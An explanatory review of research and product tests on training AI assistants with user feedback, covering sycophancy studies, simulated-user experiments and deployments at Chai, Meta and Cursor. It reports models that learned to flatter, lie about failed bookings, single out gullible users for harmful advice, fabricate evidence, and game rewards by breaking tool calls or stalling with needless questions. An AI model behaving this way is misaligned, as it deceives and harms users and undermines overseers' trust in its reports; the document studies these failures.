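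A lower willingness to apologize does not always mean worse judgement. In the live chats, the chatbot heard only one side of a real quarrel, and nobody asked the other party. Some participants were presumably in the right, and the flattering version might have been better for people who apologize too readily. This is less of a problem for the imagined dilemmas, because outsiders had already judged the person to be at fault.

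### Liking a conversation and learning from it

Hall and Hart (2026), in *Computers in Human Behavior*, added a comparison with an ordinary chatbot. According to Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, each of 438 people chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots: one that validated their view, one that challenged it, and a popular model with its default settings.

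People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on enjoyment and on how hard people thought.

Whether explicit feedback rewards flattery may depend on the question, since asking users if they enjoyed a conversation favours a validating chatbot, while asking if they learned something favours a challenging one. A thumbs-up button leaves users to decide which question they are answering. Asking a more specific question may not be enough, however, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated flattering advice higher on quality, not just on pleasantness.

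The usual ranking of explicit above implicit feedback doesn't hold here either. A developer that chose between the chatbots by reply length, a behavioural measure of the kind a feed might log, would have picked the one that challenged users and made them think. Asking users whether they would come back would have led it to pick the validating one. But a company that trained on reply length would soon find other ways to make people write more.

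Developers can make an assistant less agreeable. Lee reports that instructing models not to reinforce users' beliefs just to please them reduced affirming replies by 73.8% across eight models, in simulated conversations with users who held delusional beliefs. But developers who give this instruction could lose business if real users resemble Hall and Hart's participants, who were less willing to return to a chatbot that disagreed with them.

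### What people don't know when they rate an answer

People don't appear to notice their preference for agreement or allow for it, which makes it more of a problem. According to Stanford University (2026), participants in Cheng's experiments rated the flattering and unflattering models as equally objective. One reason may be that the replies rarely stated outright that the user was right. One user, who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, asked whether this was wrong, and the reply called it "unconventional" in a detached, academic tone. Participants who thought the model was objective were also swayed more by flattery.

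In one of the experiments with imagined dilemmas, Cheng and colleagues told some people that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had, although an AI had written every reply. People trusted the replies labelled as AI less and rated them lower, but flattery changed their view of the conflict just as much. A user can therefore be sceptical of assistants in general and still reward the one that agrees with them.

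Paid raters may have the same weakness. Lee summarizes a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, in which human raters more often chose answers that matched a user's stated views and sometimes preferred well-written flattery to a correct answer. In Cheng's experiments, people who only imagined a dilemma shifted further than those who discussed their own, so having no stake in the user's quarrel may not protect a rater. A rater who tries to see things as the user does may also adopt the user's bias.

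Ratings can also miss delayed effects, because people rate an answer within seconds or minutes, while the effects of advice about a job or a marriage may take months to appear. Lee cites a South Korean government survey of 1,019 people who had used generative AI in the previous month. Of these, 449 had used it for mental health or counselling, and 17.8% of those, about 80 people, said they had made a major decision on its advice, such as quitting a job or ending a relationship. None of them could have known at the end of the chat whether the advice was good. Even if they returned later to report a bad outcome, the developer would have to trace it to one conversation among many.

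People click on posts in a feed, and rate an assistant's answers, before they know whether either served them well. A reader can at least see that a tweet is angry, but bad advice can look exactly like good advice.

People also miss plain factual errors. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. According to *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026), people declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% of the time with it. Their accuracy fell from 27% to 9% with AI, while their confidence nearly doubled.

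Every piece of advice in that design was wrong, so the results don't show how often assistants mislead people in practice, and they don't include satisfaction ratings. But someone made more confident by a wrong answer has no obvious reason to rate it poorly, and a developer that treats a thumbs-up as a sign of accuracy will reward the error.

### Tasks where the user can check the result

Most of this evidence comes from personal advice, where ratings are least reliable. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) notes that earlier research on sycophancy mostly covered tasks with clear right and wrong answers, such as coding, whereas emotional support has no such standard. This difference matters for ratings because a programmer can run a function to see whether it works, regardless of any compliments that come with it.

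A little checking may go a long way. Imagine that users choose between a correct answer and a more pleasing one that is wrong. When they don't check, 60% choose the pleasing answer. When they do, only 5% choose it. If a share c of users check, the pleasing answer wins the overall vote only when

0.60 × (1 − c) + 0.05 × c > 0.50

which means that c must be below about 18%. If 80% of the users who don't check fall for the pleasing answer, the threshold rises to 40%. For code that either runs or crashes, nearly everyone checks without meaning to. For advice about an argument with a sister, almost nobody can, and the ratings then carry only the preference for being pleased.

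People also judge answers more carefully when they stand to lose from a mistake. When Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants for correct answers and penalized wrong ones, the participants sought and followed the AI's advice less, answered more accurately and declined to answer more often. They still declined far less often than people without access to AI. A company that relies on code it bought through an assistant has a similar incentive to find faults, so its complaints are probably more informative than a casual user's thumbs-up.

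Users can also miss faults when they check an answer. Code can pass the one test its user tries but fail on unusual input, or contain a security hole that nobody finds for a year. The user has then judged the code as prematurely as they would judge advice, although a specialist or an automated test might still catch the fault.

Personal advice needs a different standard. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* offers one based on readers' judgments. In three samples totalling 877 people, participants read conversations between a user and a chatbot and rated how the chatbot behaved. A developer could use such ratings to penalize flattery that the user enjoyed. The user's approval would then no longer define a good answer, and someone would have to decide how much comfort is too much. A grieving person, for example, may want sympathy more than a counterargument. A group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital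 Economy doubts whether sycophancy is always a problem and is running experiments on how people respond to different amounts of it.

### One conversation and months of use

Participants in Hall and Hart's study and in Cheng's live experiment had one conversation each. Both studies asked people whether they would use the chatbot again, but not whether they did. Cheng's participants also said how willing they were to repair a relationship, but nobody followed up to see who apologized.

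The preference for flattery could weaken or strengthen over months. Users might tire of constant praise, or notice after two bad decisions that their assistant never objects, and begin to rate it lower. An assistant that challenges them might slowly earn their trust. Alternatively, people might get used to agreement, stop asking friends who would argue with them, and find even mild criticism unpleasant. Single-session studies show that people prefer flattery at first, which is enough to bias training on individual replies, but they can't show how that preference changes or whether a flattering or a challenging assistant would keep more users for a year.

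The best-known longer experiment is a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports that 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot, about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use with questionnaires, which *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists.

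People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. But the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so lonely people may have talked to the chatbot more. The differences between the assigned conditions were smaller and less consistent. Voice seemed at first to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations made people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to leave them less dependent.

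"Dependence" here means a score on a questionnaire, not a diagnosis. According to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, a later review of 12 studies found that people form meaningful connections with robots and chatbots, but it did not find that these connections amount to true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

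The trial also varied voice and topic, not flattery, so it can't show whether people keep rewarding an assistant that agrees with them. To test that, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a flattering or a frank assistant for several months and have them rate each piece of advice twice, right after receiving it and again once they knew the results. The gap between the two sets of ratings would measure how often people reward advice they later wish they hadn't taken. Ideally, researchers would also ask the friends and partners on the other side of the quarrels for their views.

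## Training experiments with simulated users

The user studies can't show whether a model trained on people's ratings would learn to flatter or mislead them, because the chatbots in those studies didn't learn from the participants. To find out, researchers have to train a model on users' reactions, which could harm users who were, for example, trying to give up drugs. They have therefore used other language models to play the users.

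### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and a second model rated its replies from 1 to 10 as the user would. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the model to write more replies like the first group and fewer like the second, then repeated the process with the updated model.

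The experiment had four settings with 28 variants, such as gambling or smoking, and 128,000 starting prompts written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Setting | Variants | Starting prompts | What earned a high rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 76,800 | Supporting a harmful wish | To encourage the wish and leave out the consequences |
| Booking assistance | 4 | 12,800 | Not mentioning an error | To hide failed bookings |
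| Advice on actions | 8 | 25,600 | The user trying something harmful and enjoying it | To play down the risks so that the user would try it |
| Political questions | 4 | 12,800 | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

Before training, the model behaved well except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. One simulated user, a pharmacist, wanted to sell medication from her workplace to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested ways to avoid detection.

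Only the advice setting closely matches Russell's account of feeds. There, the model raised its later ratings by changing what the user did next, because a user who tried smoking and enjoyed it rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Showing item B in the two-step example is the same strategy. In therapy talk and political questions, users rated the model's single reply immediately, so the model only had to give them what they already wanted.

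### A failed booking reported as a success

In the booking setting, a user asked for a flight, hotel room, restaurant table or event ticket and supplied the details. The assistant called a booking tool, which always returned an error. The user could see the assistant's messages but not the tool call, and tended to give a low rating if the assistant mentioned the error.

The trained assistant often told the user that the booking had succeeded, typically with invented details. It also learned to cast doubt on the plan, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Sometimes it asked for more information, as if it had not yet tried to book.

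The researchers made this deception easy for the assistant to discover. They told the assistant in its instructions that users couldn't see errors and wouldn't know about one unless the assistant mentioned it. They told the simulator that the user didn't like errors. Because every booking failed, the assistant could never earn a good rating by doing its job. But they also instructed the assistant not to give ticket details unless a tool call had succeeded, and it learned in training to break that rule.

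A longer horizon might have helped, as it does with clickbait, because the traveller's anger at the airport would then have lowered the reward for lying. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce more harm than it did with short conversations. Even the longer conversations would have ended long before the traveller reached the airport.

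Assistants can also make false reports without this kind of training. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash questions that it could answer only with a tool, then made the tool return nothing usable. They counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value that the tool's output couldn't support or invented a reason for refusing. With ordinary instructions, 14.1% of replies were dishonest overall, but the rate was zero when the tool returned a clear error and 45.3% when it reported success but blacked out the requested value.

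The booking tool in Williams's experiment returned clear errors, which suggests that the assistant lied because of its training, not because it misunderstood what had happened. Sethi and colleagues cut dishonest replies from untrained models to 0.87% by requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered. But a model trained on ratings that penalize honesty might learn to misreport this.

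More capable agents also report success falsely. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. When an agent failed at an airline or retail task, it claimed success 45% to 48% of the time. For telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result, the figure was 3%. Advani does not attribute this difference to the checking, because telecom was the only group of tasks that allowed it and may have differed in other ways.

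*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios* (2026) describes another test, in which an agent told its user that a booking was complete and put two flights in the user's calendar without verifying the confirmation. Such cases show that users face this risk in practice, but they don't show that training on user ratings caused it. Williams's experiment is more informative about the cause because the same model behaved differently before and after training.

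### Singling out 2% of users

Few real people would reward a therapist for recommending drugs, so the researchers also ran the therapy setting with a mixed population of simulated users. Most rated the model highly for discouraging the harmful behaviour, but a minority, whom the researchers called "gameable", still rewarded it for encouraging the behaviour. The model's input also included notes describing the gameable users as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

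Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The researchers tested a version trained with 10% gameable users on two simulated restaurant owners who differed only in their character traits. Both were three days off methamphetamine and worried about staying awake at work. The model urged the one with a dependent personality to take the drug and suggested exercise or meditation to the other.

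This selectivity follows from the incentives. Suppose encouragement gains as many rating points with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. It then raises the expected rating only when the user is more likely than not to be gameable. If 2% of users are gameable, the model needs a cue that is more than 49 times as common among them as among other users (0.98 / 0.02). A note calling someone gullible easily meets that standard in a simulation where the researchers add such notes only for gameable users.

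The word "gullible" seemed to make gameable users easy to identify, so the researchers tried other cues and made half the users gameable. In one version, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned this difference faster than it had with the notes on gullibility, perhaps because its safety training made it more careful with people described as vulnerable. In another version, both groups started with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart during the conversation. It gave harmful replies to 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others, so targeting can also reach people who would never have rewarded it.

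An assistant that remembers past conversations has many possible cues about its user. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target individually, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. When users rate the replies themselves, training can connect a person's traits with the replies that person rewards. Real cues are probably less reliable than the simulated ones, so a minority of 2% would be harder to find.

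### Remedies that backfired and tests that missed the problem

The researchers first tried to prevent the harm by mixing ordinary safety examples into each round of training. This did little to prevent harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data. But it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests, so a developer who relied on them might have thought it had worked.

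They then asked GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried a general instruction, a long list of principles, and a five-point scale with a strict cut-off. They also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples instead of discarding them. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best in every case.

In the booking setting, the filter stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Training then favoured replies that discouraged the user from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. One simulated user wanted to fly to Bali but was nervous about the monkeys there. After the flight search failed, the model trained with the filter planned to suggest other dates or destinations that might involve fewer monkeys. The filter model could see the failed tool calls, and its instructions listed hiding errors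 from the user as an example of deception, but it missed many of these replies.

Better detection might not have been enough either. In therapy talk and political questions, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained, because the highest-rated of those also tended towards harm.

Standard tests missed much of this. The researchers used two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and training on user feedback often left the scores unchanged. When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The tests asked the model to answer quiz questions, comment on poems and arguments, and complete sentences, so they contained nothing like the notes that triggered the harmful advice.

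A developer can do better by sampling real conversations. A random sample of 100 would include at least one of the 2% about 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), although someone would still have to recognize the harmful reply. Newer tests also measure manipulation directly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments in which people in the US, the UK and India talked with a model about public policy, finance or health. The experiments tracked both the model's use of manipulative techniques and changes in what participants believed and did.

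### How much depends on the simulation

The experiment's main weakness is that the researchers wrote the users' preferences into the simulator. For example, they specified that a gameable overspender would like the chatbot to approve of overspending. The results show that a model can learn to find and exploit such a preference through training, but not how many real people have it. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic, because simulated users who tried something harmful had a good experience and gave higher ratings. This weakens the evidence from the only setting in which the model benefited from changing the user's later behaviour.

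Model size matters less than one might expect. The researchers found similar increases in harmful behaviour with three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. But even that is small by current standards. More capable models could show larger increases if they are better at detecting which users reward flattery, or smaller ones if their safety training is harder to undo.

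Real products also mix several reward signals. The user's rating was the only signal in this experiment, whereas Meta gave hearts a weight of at most 0.3. Suppose, with invented scores, that lying about a booking raises the user's rating by 5 points and lowers an honesty score by 3. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the lie lowers the combined reward by 0.6 points (0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6). But the honesty score falls only if the scorer has information showing that the booking failed. A reward model given only the conversation might score the lie highly too.

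Williams and colleagues cited a study with human raters to support their simulated results. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), people had a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. The paper reports that training on human preferences made the model better at convincing the raters but not better at the tasks.

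That support now looks weak. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found major bugs that they think made the training unrealistic and unusually prone to reward hacking. When they corrected them in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. Carroll had also co-led the simulated-user study, which relied on the result he now disputes. A commenter on *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a forum version of the critique, reports that Wen defends the original setup as realistic. The critics accept that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, and dispute only whether the original study showed it.

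### Winning over simulated customers, voters and readers

A company might also train a model to win over an audience rather than to please the person using it. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) did this with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text and chose their favourite.

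The simpler method trained the model to copy the version that most of the audience preferred. A second method, text feedback, also trained the model to predict the reasons audience members gave for their choices. El and Zou then compared each model before and after training, using GPT-4o to look for false claims. The table shows the results for text feedback.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | False claims before | False claims after |
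|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales pitches | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Campaign statements | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Campaign statements | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media posts | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

These happened even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. Campaign statements also used populist language more often, and more posts encouraged harmful behaviour.

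El and Zou's headline figures make the trade-off look larger and tidier than it was. El and Zou pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split, while the increases in deception are percentages of low starting rates. The sales and vote pairs also combine results from different trained models.

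The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more misleading pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The result for Qwen's social media posts is much stronger, as false posts rose from about 17 to about 49. But Llama's posts became both more truthful and more popular.

The results also depended on how the audience was simulated. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described by age, income and similar traits instead of by short biographies. Misleading sales pitches and populism still increased on average, but disinformation in campaign statements did not, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

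The gains in persuasion may carry over to real people. When human participants compared product descriptions from Llama before and after training, they preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly as the simulation predicted. This test covered only sales and didn't examine whether people preferred the misleading descriptions. El and Zou note that real users could use outside knowledge to penalize false claims, which the simulated audience may have been unable to recognize.

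### Persuading a simulated juror

Training a model only to persuade can make it fabricate much more. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small Qwen3 models acted as prosecutors in cases from London's Old Bailey court. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify claims the model had made up. The reward was essentially the increase in a simulated juror's belief that the defendant was guilty.

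For jurors who initially put the probability of guilt at 10%, training increased the average change in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for the smaller of the two main models. Fabricated claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The models also fabricated more when they later played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they hadn't trained for.

Honest techniques, such as logical argument, were also associated with larger changes in belief. The model could therefore raise its reward without fabricating, but the reward did not favour honest persuasion over invention. Wei and colleagues listed the acceptable and unacceptable techniques in the model's instructions. This helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. Sometimes a model correctly identified the forbidden techniques in its written reasoning but still used them in its argument.

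Subtracting points for forbidden techniques worked better. After 200 training steps, the smaller model used 57% fewer of them, and starting from examples of honest persuasion increased the reduction to 72%. The models became less persuasive than they would have been without the penalty, which a company selling persuasion might not accept. The improvement may be somewhat overstated, because the model that assigned the penalties also measured the results.

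This is more encouraging than Williams's experience with filters, but honesty was easier to enforce in the courtroom because the checking model had a complete list of the evidence. A therapy chatbot's developer has no similar list of everything that would be good for a user.

### Learned influence or planning

All three training experiments provide evidence of learned influence. The models produced more of whatever had influenced their simulated users, and in the booking and therapy settings this included behaviour that the original model almost never showed. Williams and colleagues added some company-level optimization by picking the highest-reward version to evaluate, as a company probably would.

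Planning towards a score is harder to establish, because a model can make the same false statement with or without planning. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly assures a user that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may do so because training rewarded agreement, or because it aims to keep the user engaged and the user's false belief helps it do that.

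Some of Williams's models carried their habits into new situations. A model trained only to give advice on actions consistently lied about bookings when the researchers tested it in the booking setting. The model was doing more than repeating a memorized reply, but a general tendency to tell people what they want to hear would explain the lies even if the model had no plan.

The models' written reasoning sometimes suggests planning, but Williams and colleagues caution that it may not reflect how a model chose its reply. In one case, the model wrote that it needed to validate the restaurant owner's beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy", but the researchers had pressed it to keep questioning its motives until it reached the deepest one. The model had not used written reasoning during training, and most of its explanations claimed that the harmful advice was for the user's own good. Williams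 and colleagues think the model may have been justifying behaviour that training had already rewarded.

Wei and colleagues found more direct evidence against deliberate deception in some cases. They asked their models whether the models' own fabricated claims were true. As training progressed, the models became worse at recognizing the same fabrications, and they made more mistakes while still playing the prosecutor. A model that mistakes an invented fact for a real one isn't using it to deceive anyone deliberately. But teaching the models to detect fabrications almost perfectly hardly changed how often they used forbidden techniques, so ignorance can't be the whole explanation either.

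To help determine whether the trained booking assistant lies out of habit or as part of a plan to get high ratings, researchers could tell it that its new users check every reservation and give high ratings only for honest reports. An assistant that was planning should stop lying at once, while one that had learned a habit might continue until further training removed it.

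## Live product tests that trained models on user reactions

Simulated users reward whatever researchers have told them to reward. To learn how real people's reactions change a model, a company has to train on those reactions and release the result. Three companies have published enough detail to compare four such systems: Chai Research's companion chatbots, Meta's general assistant, Cursor's coding agent and a Meta tool that writes advertisements. Each company ran A/B tests, which give causal evidence for the gains. But company staff wrote nearly all the accounts and mostly measured what the company wanted to improve.

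### Chai's choice among four replies

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with bots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, wanted to make these chats more engaging without paying anyone to rate replies. They used a version of GPT-J, a small model by current standards, that had been fine-tuned on novels. Each time a user sent a message, the chatbot generated four replies, a reward model scored them, and the user saw only the highest-scoring one.

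Chai trained only the reward model on users' behaviour, so the chatbot itself did not learn from them. The system therefore worked much like a feed recommender, except that it selected from just four replies, all generated moments earlier.

The researchers compared three reward models. The first predicted whether the user would keep talking, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing a button to get a different one (a "retry"), and the third whether both would happen. Each was used with a separate group of new users for 30 days, while another group used the chatbot without a reward model. The table shows the changes relative to that group.

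| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting whether people would keep talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that people would reject barely lengthened conversations but raised retention twice as much. The retention figures have margins of error of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the bottom two rows could be due to chance.

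Chai's usual procedure would probably have missed this. The company normally gave a reward model a 30-day test only if it beat the previous best on conversation length, measured over as little as twelve hours. A model that lengthened conversations by 3.6% would have had little chance of passing.

The reward models all predicted what the user would do over the next message or two. The company used a 30-day horizon only when it compared versions. This is company-level optimization, and its results depend heavily on when the company takes its measurements.

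Predicting which replies users disliked was more useful for lengthening conversations than predicting which ones they rated highest. Chai asked users to rate some replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, within the margin of error. Models that predicted at least two or at least three stars lengthened them by about 9%.

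The gains grew with more optimization. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain in conversation length. Choosing among 16 replies instead of four added almost 14%, although the paper has an "X" in place of that result's margin of error. An artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%.

Irvine and colleagues measured how much people used the app, but not whether the extra use was good for them. They also did not analyse how the winning replies differed from the losing ones. Their results show that even a crude filter can keep more people coming back, but not whether it did so by giving them better stories or by making lonely users more attached.

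### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to react with a heart, and they do so for about one message in a thousand. Choosing an emoji is a deliberate judgement, so hearts count as explicit feedback, although Han and colleagues call them an implicit signal.

Meta chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention, measured as whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The figure for thumbs-up was 5%, and more thumbs-down were associated with lower odds. Hearts therefore gave the company a quick stand-in for an outcome that takes two weeks to observe and is hard to attribute to any one reply.

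This was a correlation, however. People who already like an assistant may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back, in which case training the assistant to get more hearts wouldn't bring more people back. Han and colleagues don't report whether the training affected how many people came back.

The researchers trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions, and tested each on at least a million user prompts.

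| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase amounts to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 9.7% gain is less certain, with a confidence interval of about 1% to 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may have sent dozens.

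Han and colleagues report that the most aggressive version lost 16% of its helpfulness, but the percentage means little because a reward model's score has no natural zero. The formula for rater preferences is more informative. A gap of 0.25 points implies that a rater would prefer the original assistant's reply about 56% of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have a heart, which explains why the assistant often wrote "Bye! Sending Love!". After training, the assistant began ending conversations that the user wanted to continue. In one example it answered a greeting by saying how nice it had been to chat, and in another it answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking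 in the version with a weight of 0.1, but its goodbyes had nearly tripled.

Chai and Meta both wanted people to come back, but Chai's filter favoured replies that kept users talking, while Meta's training favoured goodbyes. Meta's assistant said goodbye even to people who had just said hello, which a system planning to retain its users would be unlikely to do. It had learned which features of a reply went with heart reactions in its training data, including some that may not have caused them. Its tone also became warmer and more cheerful, and the live test can't separate the hearts people gave for the warmth from those they gave for the goodbyes.

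The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where people had also given the most hearts. A small number of users in emotional conversations therefore helped shape how the model responded to everyone else. The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones, so it did little to prevent false answers that users would like.

### Meta's retreat from raw reactions

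Meta later became more sceptical of such signals while developing the companion characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 versions of the underlying model. The researchers tried predicting hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, written comments and whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes, but concluded that models of these signals were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

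Like hearts, thumbs-up reactions were biased towards endings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the chatbot's final answer but not to its clarifying questions, so a reward model trained on these reactions would favour long answers over useful questions. The rate of positive reactions also varied by type of conversation. A reward model could therefore score well by detecting romantic role-play, regardless of the reply's quality.

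Nie and colleagues used two of the signals to help choose training examples, but based the main reward on trained annotators' judgments. Engagement still influenced training because the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were. The company also tested each new version on users for seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The best results were an 8.8% increase in how regularly people used the characters and a 19.4% increase in how much active users did with them.

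Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, but active users' engagement fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also risen sharply. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that a model has learned to exploit the reward model's errors.

The A/B test with real users exposed a bad version of the model in this case. Because the test measured engagement, it could detect a model that bored people, but one that kept them talking by flattering them would have passed.

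### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor makes a code editor with an AI agent that can read a project, change its files and run commands. In March 2026 the company described how it trains Composer, its own coding model, on its users' reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a programmer is much harder to simulate than a programmer's computer, so they use real programmers.

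Cursor releases a version of Composer, collects billions of tokens (word fragments) from its interactions with users, converts their reactions into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. Cursor then checks the new version for regressions on its own coding tests and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours. Speed matters because rewards are most informative about the version that produced the behaviour, and training a model on an older version's data is more likely to change it too much.

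Cursor infers users' reactions mainly from what they do with the code. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how the company tracks the fraction of the agent's changes that remain in the project after fixed periods. Cursor also uses a language model to read the user's next message. If the user moves on to another feature, the agent probably succeeded, while a pasted error report suggests that it didn't. Both signals are implicit feedback, because the user is continuing to work rather than grading the agent.

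In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the share of edits that persisted rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company doesn't give the starting rates or the margins of error. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster, which may explain part of the fall in dissatisfied messages, given how Chai's users reacted to a one-second delay.

Composer also found two ways to avoid bad rewards. One was to make broken tool calls on purpose, such as an invalid command to read a file, when it was likely to fail. This worked because Cursor had been discarding examples with broken calls. Say a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0. If the chance of success is p, an honest attempt scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. This is below 0 whenever p is below one half, so the model then does better by breaking the call. Cursor removed the incentive by counting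 broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to ask needless questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply until the company changed the reward.

Trial and error would be enough for Composer to learn to make broken calls, though Jackson and colleagues' phrase "figured out" suggests planning. A model that sometimes broke a call on a hard task would avoid the penalty, and training would make it do so more often. This would require the model to recognize hard tasks, but not to have any information about how Cursor processed its data.

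Cursor had deliberately built a similar incentive into Tab, its autocomplete feature. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts a suggestion, its expected reward is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so the model should show nothing when p is below 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), but users had fewer bad ones to ignore.

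Learning to avoid attempts that were unlikely to succeed improved autocomplete, where showing nothing is useful because the user hasn't asked for a suggestion. In Composer, the same behavior was reward hacking, because a user who had asked for a bug fix was left without one.

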